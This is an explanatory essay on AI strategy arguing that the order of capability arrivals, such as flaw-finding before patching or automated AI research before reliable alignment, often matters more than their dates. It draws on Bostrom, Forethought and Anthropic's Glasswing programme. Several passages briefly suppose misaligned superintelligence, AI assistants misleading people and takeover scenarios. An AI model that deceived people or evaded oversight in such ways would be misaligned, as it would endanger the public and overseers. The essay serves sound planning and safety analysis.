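# The order in which AI capabilities arrive, and when it matters more than the dates

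## What it means for one AI capability to arrive before another

Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly concern dates, such as the year AI systems will be able to run a research laboratory unaided. But many decisions depend at least as much on which of two abilities comes first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in 2002 for dangerous technologies in general, and AI companies now act on versions of it when they decide who may use a new model and when.

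Software security provides an example. Most large programs contain flaws that an intruder could use to steal data or take over a machine. One capability is using AI to find these flaws quickly and cheaply. The other is fixing flaws as fast as AI finds them and getting the fixes onto the machines that need them. Suppose one arrives in January 2030 and the other in January 2031. If fixing comes first, people and tools are ready to handle the many flaws that AI finds in 2031, and software ends up safer than before. If finding comes first, anyone with a capable model has a year to break into systems through flaws that nobody has had time to fix. A forecaster who got both months right, but didn't know which capability would arrive first, couldn't tell a hospital's IT department whether to expect a surge in break-ins during 2030.

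In fact, the ability to find software flaws came first. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began letting about 50 organisations search their own software with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Within weeks they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on the programme, states that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and that progress now depended on how quickly they could be checked, reported and repaired. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which is often maintained by volunteers. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

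By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source projects, 5,087 reports sent to maintainers and 629 repairs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. It is therefore fairer to compare repairs with reports, about one in eight of which had led to a fix. Some of the reports were false alarms. The security firm VulnCheck, a persistent critic of the programme, points out that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for moving data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used only two of them. This is evidence against the more alarming accounts,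 but it is limited because defenders had this model before attackers did, and the count leaves out any flaw that an attacker found independently.

The order has already changed at least one practical rule. Conventionally, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maintainer privately and waits about 90 days before publishing it. The wait protects users only while nobody else finds the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that such rules assumed that humans would make the repairs at human speed and that others were unlikely to rediscover the flaw, and that neither assumption still holds. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the company will wait 30 days in serious cases and 45 in the rest. Secrecy during the wait also protects users less than it used to. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer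 whose AI agents were given a rough idea of what a flaw concerned and worked out how to exploit it before the public fix was available.

### Thresholds, order and gap

To say that one AI capability arrived before another, we need a *capability threshold* for each, meaning a stated level of performance on a stated kind of work that AI systems either have or have not reached. "AI is good at hacking" is not a threshold, because two people could look at the same system and disagree. A test score works better. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026 on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws. They therefore crossed a 50% threshold at some point in between, though this doesn't show whether 50% on CyberGym matters to, for example, a hospital.

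A *date forecast* is a probability distribution over when a threshold will be reached, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2038. *Order* means which of two thresholds is reached first, whatever the dates. The *gap* is the time between the first and the second.

In each pair, the *dangerous capability* is the one that raises a particular risk, and the *protective capability* is the one that lowers the risk from the other. These labels describe roles, and the same capability can fill either one. Skill at finding flaws, for example, helps a burglar exploit them but is also needed to repair them. People also disagree about which technologies count as "protective".

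Suppose a dangerous capability arrives at date D and a protective one at date P. If P − D is positive, the danger comes first and the world is exposed for that long. If it is negative, the protection is ready in time. Adding five years to both dates changes neither the order nor the gap. This is why a person can be unsure by a decade about dates and still be fairly sure of an order, for instance when the second capability cannot work without the first. Conversely, when two good date forecasts fall close together, either order may be about equally likely.

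Dates still matter. The length of the gap between two capabilities counts as well as their order, because a week of exposure is a nuisance but three years may be a disaster. A hospital that needs eighteen months to replace its old machines also has to know whether it has that long.

### Automated AI research and alignment

Much of the argument about order in AI concerns *automated AI research*, which means AI systems doing most of the work of improving AI systems. That work consists of thinking up changes to the way a model learns, writing the code, running experiments, judging the results and choosing what to try next. It is limited by how fast people can work and how many of them there are. If AI systems took over most of it, each generation could help to build the next, and other capabilities, including dangerous ones, might follow much faster.

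Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces some early statements of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that the field should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. Soon afterwards the researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. They added that the system's makers need to understand why their confidence in it is justified, and that seeming to behave well is not enough. *Reliable alignment methods* are techniques that both make an AI system act as intended and come with evidence strong enough to rely on them.

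If such methods come first, developers can check a system before they let it work on its successor. If automated research comes first, systems whose conduct nobody can verify will do that work, and there may be less time left to find the methods. Those systems may also be the best help available in finding them, which makes this pair harder to judge than the one from software security. Nielsen points out that a method that works for one company's system does nothing about the systems of a rival or an enemy who does not use it. A protective technique may therefore exist for years before it protects anyone.

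### Bostrom's argument about sequence

Bostrom came to the subject through existential risks, his term for risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), his case for paying attention to the order in which technologies arrive starts from the weakness of bans. He argued that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it. The world has many independent powers and limited means of watching them, and a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories is easy to hide. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as an ozone-destroying chemical, because a few illegal tonnes do limited harm. But a single breach could be fatal if the product is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

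Bostrom thought people can affect how fast various technologies develop and possibly the order in which they arrive, though how much influence "we" have depends on who "we" are. The resulting policy, which he named *differential technological development*, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all any that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He counted work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a country he regarded as responsible did it first.

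Nielsen thinks the opening step is too dismissive of bans, since people still fit locks even though a lock does not stop a determined burglar. He also suggests that public opposition may have stopped or long delayed some commercially promising kinds of nuclear technology, mainly by making them expensive to pursue. If he is right, Bostrom understated what a partial ban can do. The argument about sequence still holds, because a ban that only delays a dangerous technology may let the protective one arrive first.

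Bostrom gave three examples of a desirable sequence. The first concerns molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of machines atom by atom. He feared bacterium-sized robots that could copy themselves and eat up the biosphere, and he thought they would be much easier to make than any worldwide defence against them. He therefore wanted defences in place before offensive nanotechnology became available to many independent powers, though not necessarily before it was invented. He argued that if persuasion failed, states might have to use force against a country that refused controls. He also thought that even if defences came first, states could still start a nanotechnology arms race.

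In biology, he wanted vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests sooner, and biological weapons as late as possible. He saw no guarantee that defence would keep up. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open literature.

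His third example now reads strangely. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He knew it was dangerous: the same paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways in which humanity could die out. But he held that people would have to face that danger sooner or later in any case. A superintelligence could give advice on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first destructive replicators and a working defence. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. (He allowed one exception. Nanotechnology might help people to copy human minds into computers, which some thought a better route to superintelligence.)

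In an invented example, superintelligence carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and nanotechnology carries 10% if people face it alone but 2% if a superintelligence helps them. With superintelligence first, the chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.98, or about 78%. With nanotechnology first, it is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. Superintelligence first is safer whatever risk it carries, provided that risk is the same in both orders. Today that assumption looks like the argument's weak point. If researchers use the extra years before superintelligence to make progress on alignment and halve its risk to 10%, nanotechnology first gives 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, and becomes the safer order. Nielsen instead disputes the assumption behind the 2%, because a superintelligence might help the makers of replicators more than it helps the defenders.

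Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and he wonders how much this change merely reflects what people happen to worry about. In 2002, more people publicly feared nanotechnology than AI, and by 2024 the reverse was true. He still does not dismiss the old view, and has come to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will be essential. The preferred order of two technologies can evidently reverse within about twenty years, before either arrives, because people revise their estimates of the risks.

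### From nanotechnology to AI policy

The term spread slowly at first. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on the risks of AI, widened it to "differential intellectual progress", the hope that wisdom and understanding of risks would grow faster than technical power. Bostrom applied his idea to the governance of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential technological development*, a funder of scientific research used the term to ask which fields, including AI and bioengineering, it would be good to speed up and which might add to the risks. The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the strategy in *The Precipice* (2020) because it may be possible to speed up protective technologies even where stopping a risky one is not.

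By 2025 policy analysts were applying the idea to particular AI models. They wrote of *differential access*, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than attackers have, and of the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability. The research organisation Forethought has argued more broadly for studying the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Anthropic's 2026 programme put differential access into practice. Its declared aim was to secure important software before attackers could use capable models against it, which is similar to what Bostrom had wanted for nanotechnology. In August the company extended access to more defenders and announced a $35 million fund for the security of open-source software, where repairs had fallen behind (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*,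 2026).

Anyone who draws up or approves such a plan needs to know whether the decision would change if the order changed, or only if the dates did. They need to define both thresholds precisely enough that two observers would agree on which came first. They also need to estimate the probability of that order and know how often similar forecasts have come true. Evidence from AI research, cyber security and biology can then show how much protection the preferred order has given in practice, or could give. Finally, they need to judge whether anyone can change the order, or whether nobody can and the money would do more good spent on preparing for the order they don't want.

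## Deciding whether a choice depends on order or on dates

The case for basing a plan on order depends on three premises, all of which must be true. First, the best action depends on which threshold is crossed first. Second, once the order is fixed, the date makes little difference to how the possible actions rank. Third, someone can learn or influence the order with reasonable effort and expense. For example, a hospital that would take its oldest machines off the internet whichever threshold came first gains nothing from a forecast of order, because the first premise is false.

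### Choices that reverse with the order

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) uses three imagined trajectories to argue that priorities depend on the order in which capabilities arrive. In one, the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives while institutions are roughly as they are today. In that case, Forethought would prepare to automate safety research, perhaps prepare for a coordinated slowdown, and leave most other problems until superintelligence can help with them.

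On the turbocharged economy path, AI first takes on larger and larger tasks across many industries. Research speeds up but still needs people. Some owners become extremely rich, and many workers lose their jobs. The intelligence explosion comes later, when AI is already a major political issue, so plans that require strong political will are more realistic. Governments may have fallen behind private companies by then, and Forethought suggests contingency plans for that, including protection against a takeover of the government.

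On the epistemics-first path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Those who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can now. Forethought would prepare for ambitious coordination, give less priority to plans that depend on today's ways of making collective decisions, and study how AI assistants might mislead large numbers of people.

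A researcher might be deciding whether to spend two years designing a safety procedure for today's regulators. The procedure suits the silent path, where those regulators will still be in charge when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. On the epistemics first path, much of the effort may be wasted, and moving every date by five years would not change that.

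Forethought concludes that understanding which changes come early would be "at least as action-guiding" as understanding AI timelines (forecasts of dates), and that it has had far less attention. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly argues in *Preparing for Launch* (2025) that the order in which capabilities appear may matter as much as which capabilities they are. Neither organisation has measured how much order matters. The three trajectories differ in more than order, because change is sudden on the silent path and builds up in public on the other two. Some of the difference in priorities may therefore come from speed. Forethought accepts that treating transformations as thresholds is a simplification, since real ones will overlap and build up gradually.

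Samuel Hammond had argued from order two years earlier, in *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. He reasons that once AI outperforms every human expert, its owners can copy it into billions of artificial workers, even if it is not yet superhuman. In the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, so if labour can be copied, capital becomes the main limit. Hammond expects the upheaval to start overwhelming institutions even before AI reaches human level, and people will need those institutions to manage superintelligence. He therefore thinks that a failure with superintelligence would most likely begin as a failure to adapt to weaker AI.

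This conclusion holds whether the upheaval starts in 2028 or 2045. Its weak point is the order, which Hammond asserts more than he defends. If one company automates its own research and keeps the artificial researchers to itself, superintelligence could arrive before the wider economy has changed much.

That possibility is one reason to plan for AGI alone and ignore whatever comes before it. Forethought treats this as a bet on the silent path and finds neither of two arguments for it convincing. The first is that progress may be so fast that AI changes little else before extremely advanced systems appear. Forethought replies that today's systems seem close to being able to transform some areas of life, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that an estimated one billion people were using chatbots every week by late 2025. The second is that people working on safety may be able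 to do an unusual amount of good on that path, because few others would be paying attention and the strategic situation would be fairly predictable. Forethought finds the proposals for the silent path often underwhelming, though it admits that this is a subjective judgement.

The second reason deserves more weight than that, because it can hold even if the silent path is unlikely. Suppose that path has a 20% chance, and a year of work does five times as much good there as on the other paths. Work aimed at the silent path is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work aimed at the rest. If it does only three times as much good, the values are 0.6 and 0.8, and work aimed at the rest is the better choice. Nobody has measured that multiple, so two people who agree about the likely order can still disagree about the multiple and make opposite plans.

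Forethought argues for working on whichever transformation comes first, because only people who live before it can prepare for it. People who live after it can work on the later ones, probably with a great deal of help from AI. This doesn't always favour the earliest change, since small transformations tend to come before big ones and some of the later ones need work to start early.

Different fields can also reach the same stage of automation at different times. In chess, people were at first stronger than machines. Then teams of people and machines beat either alone, and finally machines became so strong that a human partner added nothing. Some writers on AI strategy call the middle stage a "cyborg period". If negotiation enters this period before AI research does, governments and companies could use AI to bargain over limits on more powerful systems. If AI research and the spread of ideas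 change first, new ideologies could take hold quickly, perhaps including one that treats handing power to AI as a virtue. It might be safe to automate coordination before other sources of power, or to automate alignment research before AI research in general.

Some actions are worth taking whichever capability arrives first, so a planner can take them without a forecast. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) is based on the view that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that nobody knows how much it would speed up AI development or how severe the risks would be. It recommends policies that make sense despite that uncertainty.

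### Three reasons for wanting a technology later

Two people who both want a risky technology to arrive in fifty years instead of five may have different reasons that call for different actions. Michael Aird names three such reasons in his title, *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*.

Someone who cares about ordering wants a particular protective development to arrive before a dangerous one. Whether the dangerous one arrives in five years or fifty doesn't matter to them if the protection is equally likely to be ready. A later date helps only because it usually makes the preferred order more likely. Aird suggests forecasting which of the two will come first, speeding up the protective one, and arranging for work on the dangerous one to slow down if the protective one falls behind.

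Someone who cares about gradualness wants many small steps instead of a few big jumps, whenever they happen. Small steps give people more warnings, and more time to prepare once they can see what the technology looks like. The useful actions are forecasting how sudden progress will be, persuading developers to slow down after a breakthrough, and making sure outsiders notice breakthroughs. Delay doesn't reliably help, because if better AI software comes only after many more years of progress in computer chips, the spare computing power could make the change more sudden.

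Distance from now means more time before the dangerous technology arrives. The extra time helps if people are already working to reduce the risk and will have done more by a later date. Someone who wants a delay for this reason needs date forecasts and an estimate of how much useful work each extra year would bring, and may want to slow the technology overall. Extra time also allows for laws, norms and protections that nobody has thought of yet, while a plan about order covers only the developments its makers considered. Aird calls distance less targeted than ordering but less brittle.

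A reader of Aird's post offered an example of each from biotechnology. Cheap benchtop DNA printers should come after decent systems for screening what people make with them. Gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, should come gradually, so that people have time to observe how they work. Heritable editing of human genes should come later, once society has had time to develop norms for it.

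Anyone who campaigns for delay needs to know whether they want to change the order or only the dates. A five-year moratorium that also halts protective research leaves the order unchanged. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the general point by imagining a device that speeds up everything by the same amount. Everything would happen sooner, but no outcome would change.

### Risks of waiting and risks of moving

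Real delays change outcomes because some risks grow with time. Bostrom's book distinguished state risks from step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular situation and accumulates for as long as one stays there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, as in crossing a minefield, and its size usually doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

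A pure step risk depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step, so order matters. If developers need reliable alignment methods before they hand AI research over to AI systems, having them thirty years ahead is little better than having them three years ahead. With a state risk, the date matters directly because every further year adds to the total risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, Bostrom judged the state risks of carrying on without superintelligence to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. On that view, a decade's delay adds little state risk and may allow a lot of preparation.

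*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk of launching a superintelligent system against the background risks the world faces until the launch. Waiting gives safety work more time to make the launch less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to the background risks. The best time to launch is when waiting a little longer would add as much background risk as it removes from the launch. In an invented example, launching today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The best wait is about 22 years if the background risk is 0.2% a year, and about eight years if it is 1% a year. The best date moves by more than a decade even though the order of technologies is the same in both cases.

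The same distinction helps with the objection that the length of a gap matters more than which capability comes first. Length does matter more when the world faces a state risk, as it does while attackers have a dangerous capability that defenders can't counter. If each year of exposure carries a 5% chance of disaster, a gap of one month carries about 0.4% and a gap of three years about 14%. A planner who knows only that the danger comes first lacks most of the information they need. But if the harm comes from a single irreversible step, only the order matters, because a protection that arrives a week too late is as useless as one that arrives ten years too late.

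### What it is worth to know the order

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better people can expect to do if they have it before they choose. Imagine a hospital group in 2023, before AI could either find software flaws cheaply (the dangerous capability) or repair them at the same pace (the protective one). The group can connect its equipment to new online services (action G), or harden the equipment by replacing old machines and isolating the rest (action H). G yields 10 units of benefit if the protective capability comes first and 2 if the dangerous one does. H yields 6 and 8 in the same two cases. The group thinks that the two orders are equally likely, that early and late dates are equally likely, and that the date has no bearing on the order.

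With no further information, H has an expected value of (6 + 8) / 2 = 7 and G has an expected value of (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, so the group chooses H. If it could learn the order in advance, it would choose G when the protective capability comes first and H when the dangerous one does, which gives an expected value of (10 + 8) / 2 = 9. Knowing the order therefore adds 2 to the expected value, while knowing the date adds nothing because H is the better choice in both the early and the late case.

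Now suppose hardening takes a long time. If the dangerous capability arrives both first and early, the work has barely begun and H yields 1 instead of 8. Each column in the following table has a probability of one quarter.

| | Protective first, early | Protective first, late | Dangerous first, early | Dangerous first, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (go ahead) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| H (harden) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

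H is now worth 5.25 on average and G is still worth 6, so an uninformed group chooses G. A group that knew only the order would choose G, worth 10, when the protective capability comes first, and H, worth 4.5 on average, when the dangerous one does. Its average would be 7.25, so knowing the order adds 1.25. A group that knew only the date would choose G in the early case, for an average of 6, and H in the late case, for an average of 7. Its overall average would be 6.5, so knowing the date adds 0.5. Knowing both adds 1.5. The need for lead time has made the order less valuable to know and the date worth knowing, which it was not before.

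The two examples also assume that order and date are independent, which is rarely true, because a later date usually gives protective work more time. With the original payoffs, if the dangerous capability has an 80% chance of coming first when the dates are early and a 20% chance when they are late, knowing the date is worth 1, half as much as knowing the order. None of the payoffs depends on the date, so knowing it is useful only because it helps predict the order.

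Exact arrival dates for two capabilities would determine their order, but planners have only forecasts of those dates, and two forecasts may leave the order very uncertain. Estimating the probability of an order also requires knowing how the two dates are correlated.

### What dates still decide

Some decisions depend on dates, and a forecast of order alone doesn't settle them. A foundation that is certain of the order still has to decide whether to spend its money over three years or fifteen. A ministry that wants more security engineers has to know whether it has time to train them or must hire them from elsewhere.

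Dates also affect who lives to see the result. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more after a successful launch, the average if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97%.

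A second model lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today, and r the continuous rate at which safety work lowers that risk. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* apply it to a range of cases. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. But if a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the model recommends launching at once, because too many people would die during a delay that bought very little safety. Very fast progress shortens the wait as well. A 50% risk that falls by 90% a year justifies a wait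 of only 1.7 years.

In this model the date changes which action is best, but the model counts only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom warns at the start that he has left out other important factors, including an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. In his 2014 book, he gave future people the same weight as present ones and thought it might not matter much whether superintelligence came sooner or later, provided it came before other dangerous technologies. So how much dates matter depends partly on whose lives a planner counts. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

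Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between that point and its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the actual system and use its help. A small change in the length of the pause may therefore matter more than the same change in the date of AGI. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then, and the best pause is 1.3 years. If death rates dropped to the post-launch level as soon as AGI became available, for instance because of an effective treatment for ageing, the best pause would grow to 6.3 years. How long people should be willing to wait therefore depends on whether such a treatment arrives before or after AGI.

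### What it costs to find out

With the hospital group's original payoffs, a perfect forecast of the order was worth 2 units, and G is better than H only if the protective capability has more than a 60% chance of coming first. Real forecasts are worth less. A forecast that is right 70% of the time would be worth 0.5 units. One that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the group would never do better by acting on it. So even when a decision depends heavily on the order, trying to predict the order may not be worth the effort.

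Sometimes it is better to wait than to forecast the order, because everyone will learn it once AI reaches the first threshold. A hospital that could harden its machines in a week, for example, would not need a forecast. Forecasting the order is useful when preparation takes longer, but dates matter then too, so a planner who needs to know the order in advance will often need a date forecast as well. Bostrom reaches a related conclusion about the launch of AGI. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, a rule for responding to the results is better than any date fixed in advance.

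Forethought thinks the order of AI transformations "might be pretty malleable". To predict it, the organisation would look at what each technology requires, who is investing in it, how fast people would adopt it, and whether its arrival would mean that another technology probably already exists. Some writers on cyborg periods doubt that anyone can yet predict the path accurately, and put more faith in becoming good at correcting course. Efforts to change the order can also backfire. Bostrom thought in his 2014 book that a push to copy human minds into computers, as a safer route to superintelligence, might first produce AI that imitated parts of the brain without having human motives. Such AI would probably be more dangerous than the kind people would otherwise have built.

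### A test for a particular decision

You can adapt the table above to your own decision by giving each option a row and filling in rough guesses. If the same option is best in every column, you can choose it without further analysis. If the best option changes with the order but not between early and late, the decision depends on order. If it changes between early and late while the order stays the same, you also need a date forecast. Where harm builds up during the gap, each dangerous-first column needs splitting into a short gap and a long one before you compare the options.

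The next step is to work out how confident you would have to be about the order to switch from one row to another. If no forecast could give you that much confidence before you have to act, it is better to choose based on the current odds and to prefer an option you can still change after AI reaches the first threshold.

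## Defining the two thresholds so that "before" has a clear answer

A column headed "protective first" is useful only if people can agree afterwards on whether the protective capability came first. "Defence before offence" is too vague for that, because defence might mean a laboratory result or a feature on every phone, and offence might mean a capability held by one intelligence agency or by anyone with a laptop. Two forecasters could give the question 30% and 70% while expecting the same events. They first have to agree on a task for each side, how reliably and cheaply AI must do it, who must have the capability, and how widely it must have spread.

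In phone fraud, for example, the dangerous capability is imitating a particular person's voice in a live call, and the protective one is recognising such imitations.

### Task, reliability and cost

The choice of tasks can change a forecast by itself. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of some body of work to being able to do all of it, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. If the work is every cognitive task in the world economy, he gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and a 50% chance that it takes less than three. If it is AI research alone, the chances in the same forecast are 10% and 30%. The chances are higher for the whole economy because he expects AI to automate its own research early, so it will already be speeding up its own progress by the time it can do 20% of the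 economy's tasks.

Comparing a vague threshold with something people remember can make it precise. In its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked experts and practised forecasters what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. One possible result was that progress would become more than three times as fast. METR explained this as each year bringing as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. A tenfold speed-up would come later, so it might come after the protective threshold even if the threefold one came before it.

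Reliability can be just as easy to leave out. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs for it, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on the question *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, and one had to ask in the comments whether it concerned a 50% or an 80% success rate and what calculation would settle it.

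The two capabilities in a pair often need different levels of reliability. A fraudster whose imitation fools one person in twenty has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in a hundred calls. But a detector that wrongly flags one genuine call in a hundred will produce about 100,000 false alarms a day on a network that carries ten million daily calls, and customers will switch the detector off. A 5% success rate may therefore be enough for the dangerous threshold, while the protective threshold needs a high detection rate and a very low rate of false alarms.

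Cost matters because new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), suggests that speeding up the whole economy may require AI that is cheaper than human workers, whereas a political faction might need only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day. A sensible cost limit is whatever the intended user could pay. For example, a fraudster's calls have to cost less than they bring in on average.

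### Who has it, and how far it has spread

Some technologies stay in a few hands for a long time. Nielsen's example is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The United States pressed the company in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks that copying its technology might take well over a decade. AI models have spread faster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind the leading American ones. In both cases, the date when someone first has a capability differs from the date when a particular rival, criminal or defender has it.

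We can separate four stages in a capability's arrival. A capability is *demonstrated in a laboratory* once a system has reached the stated level in a test, whatever the cost. It is *available to a given group* once members can use such a system. It is *built into working tools* once they have a product or procedure that does the job in practice, and *in general use* once most of the people who would want it rely on it. The adaptation buffer may end before anyone has built the capability into a working tool.

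Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar sequence to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the making of products, adoption, and diffusion, and argue that each has its own speed limit. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps, and software tailored to each person. He stresses the large gap between models and products. For questions about attack and defence, the sequence also has to include who has access.

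Here are some invented dates for the phone fraud example, in months after the first successful detector.

| Stage | Recognising imitations | Imitating voices |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated in a laboratory | 0 | 6 |
| Available to phone companies / fraudsters | 9 | 12 |
| Built into working tools | 30 | 14 |
| In general use | 60 | 24 |

Detection works in the laboratory six months before the fraud tool does, but comes into general use three years after it. A fraudster needs only a working tool and a list of phone numbers, while phone companies have to fit the detector into old networks, satisfy regulators and wait for customers to replace their phones. Software security has the same problem when fixes take longer to reach users than attackers take to exploit a flaw.

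The most useful comparison for the person who answers the phone is between two different rows. That person is at risk for 46 months, from month 14, when fraudsters have a working tool, to month 60, when detection is in general use. Bostrom also compared different stages for the two sides when he gave his preferred order for nanotechnology.

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined slow AI takeoff by an unusually clear ordering of two events. Takeoff is the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Bostrom had defined slow and fast takeoff by how long this transition lasts, but nobody had said clearly what would mark its beginning and end. By Christiano's definition, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reproduces, takeoff is slow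 if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year.

A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Suppose output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in successive years, and then by 100%. Over the first four years it multiplies by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2.6, so takeoff is slow. If it instead grows by 3%, 4%, 5% and 10% before the 100% year, it rises by only 24% over those four years, and takeoff is fast. The definition needs the word "complete" because a year in which output doubles normally lies inside a four-year period in which it also doubles. Without that word, almost every takeoff would count as slow.

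The definition doesn't depend on dates because it compares only two points on the same curve, the end of the first four-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling. Shifting the whole curve thirty years later wouldn't change the answer. The same kind of comparison also works for the distant past. AI Impacts looked for times when output had doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

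The forecasting site Metaculus has one version of this question with a deadline and one without. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, set a deadline of 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's wording, and about 220 forecasters put the chance at 57%. A four-year doubling by 2050 must be at least as likely as one that also has to come before any one-year doubling. Either the two groups disagree, or many in the larger group were looking beyond 2050 or assuming that growth would speed up at some point. Christiano's wording also leaves unclear how to resolve the question if output never doubles in a single year, and a good order question should include a rule for that case.

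Forecasters can also give the order and the gap as a single number. On Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), they estimated the number of years between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above its previous peak, with the sign showing which comes first. The median was about four years. The middle half of the forecast ran from about two years in one direction to almost fifteen in the other, so forecasters gave even the less likely order at least a one-in-four chance.

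Even a precise definition can measure the wrong thing. Kokotajlo cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he argues that it could come years before growth speeds up. He cites European conquest as a precedent, since Europeans ruled most of the Americas and the East Indies by 1700 but world growth took off only around 1850. A reader replied that Britain's population was already growing fast for the time, at 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

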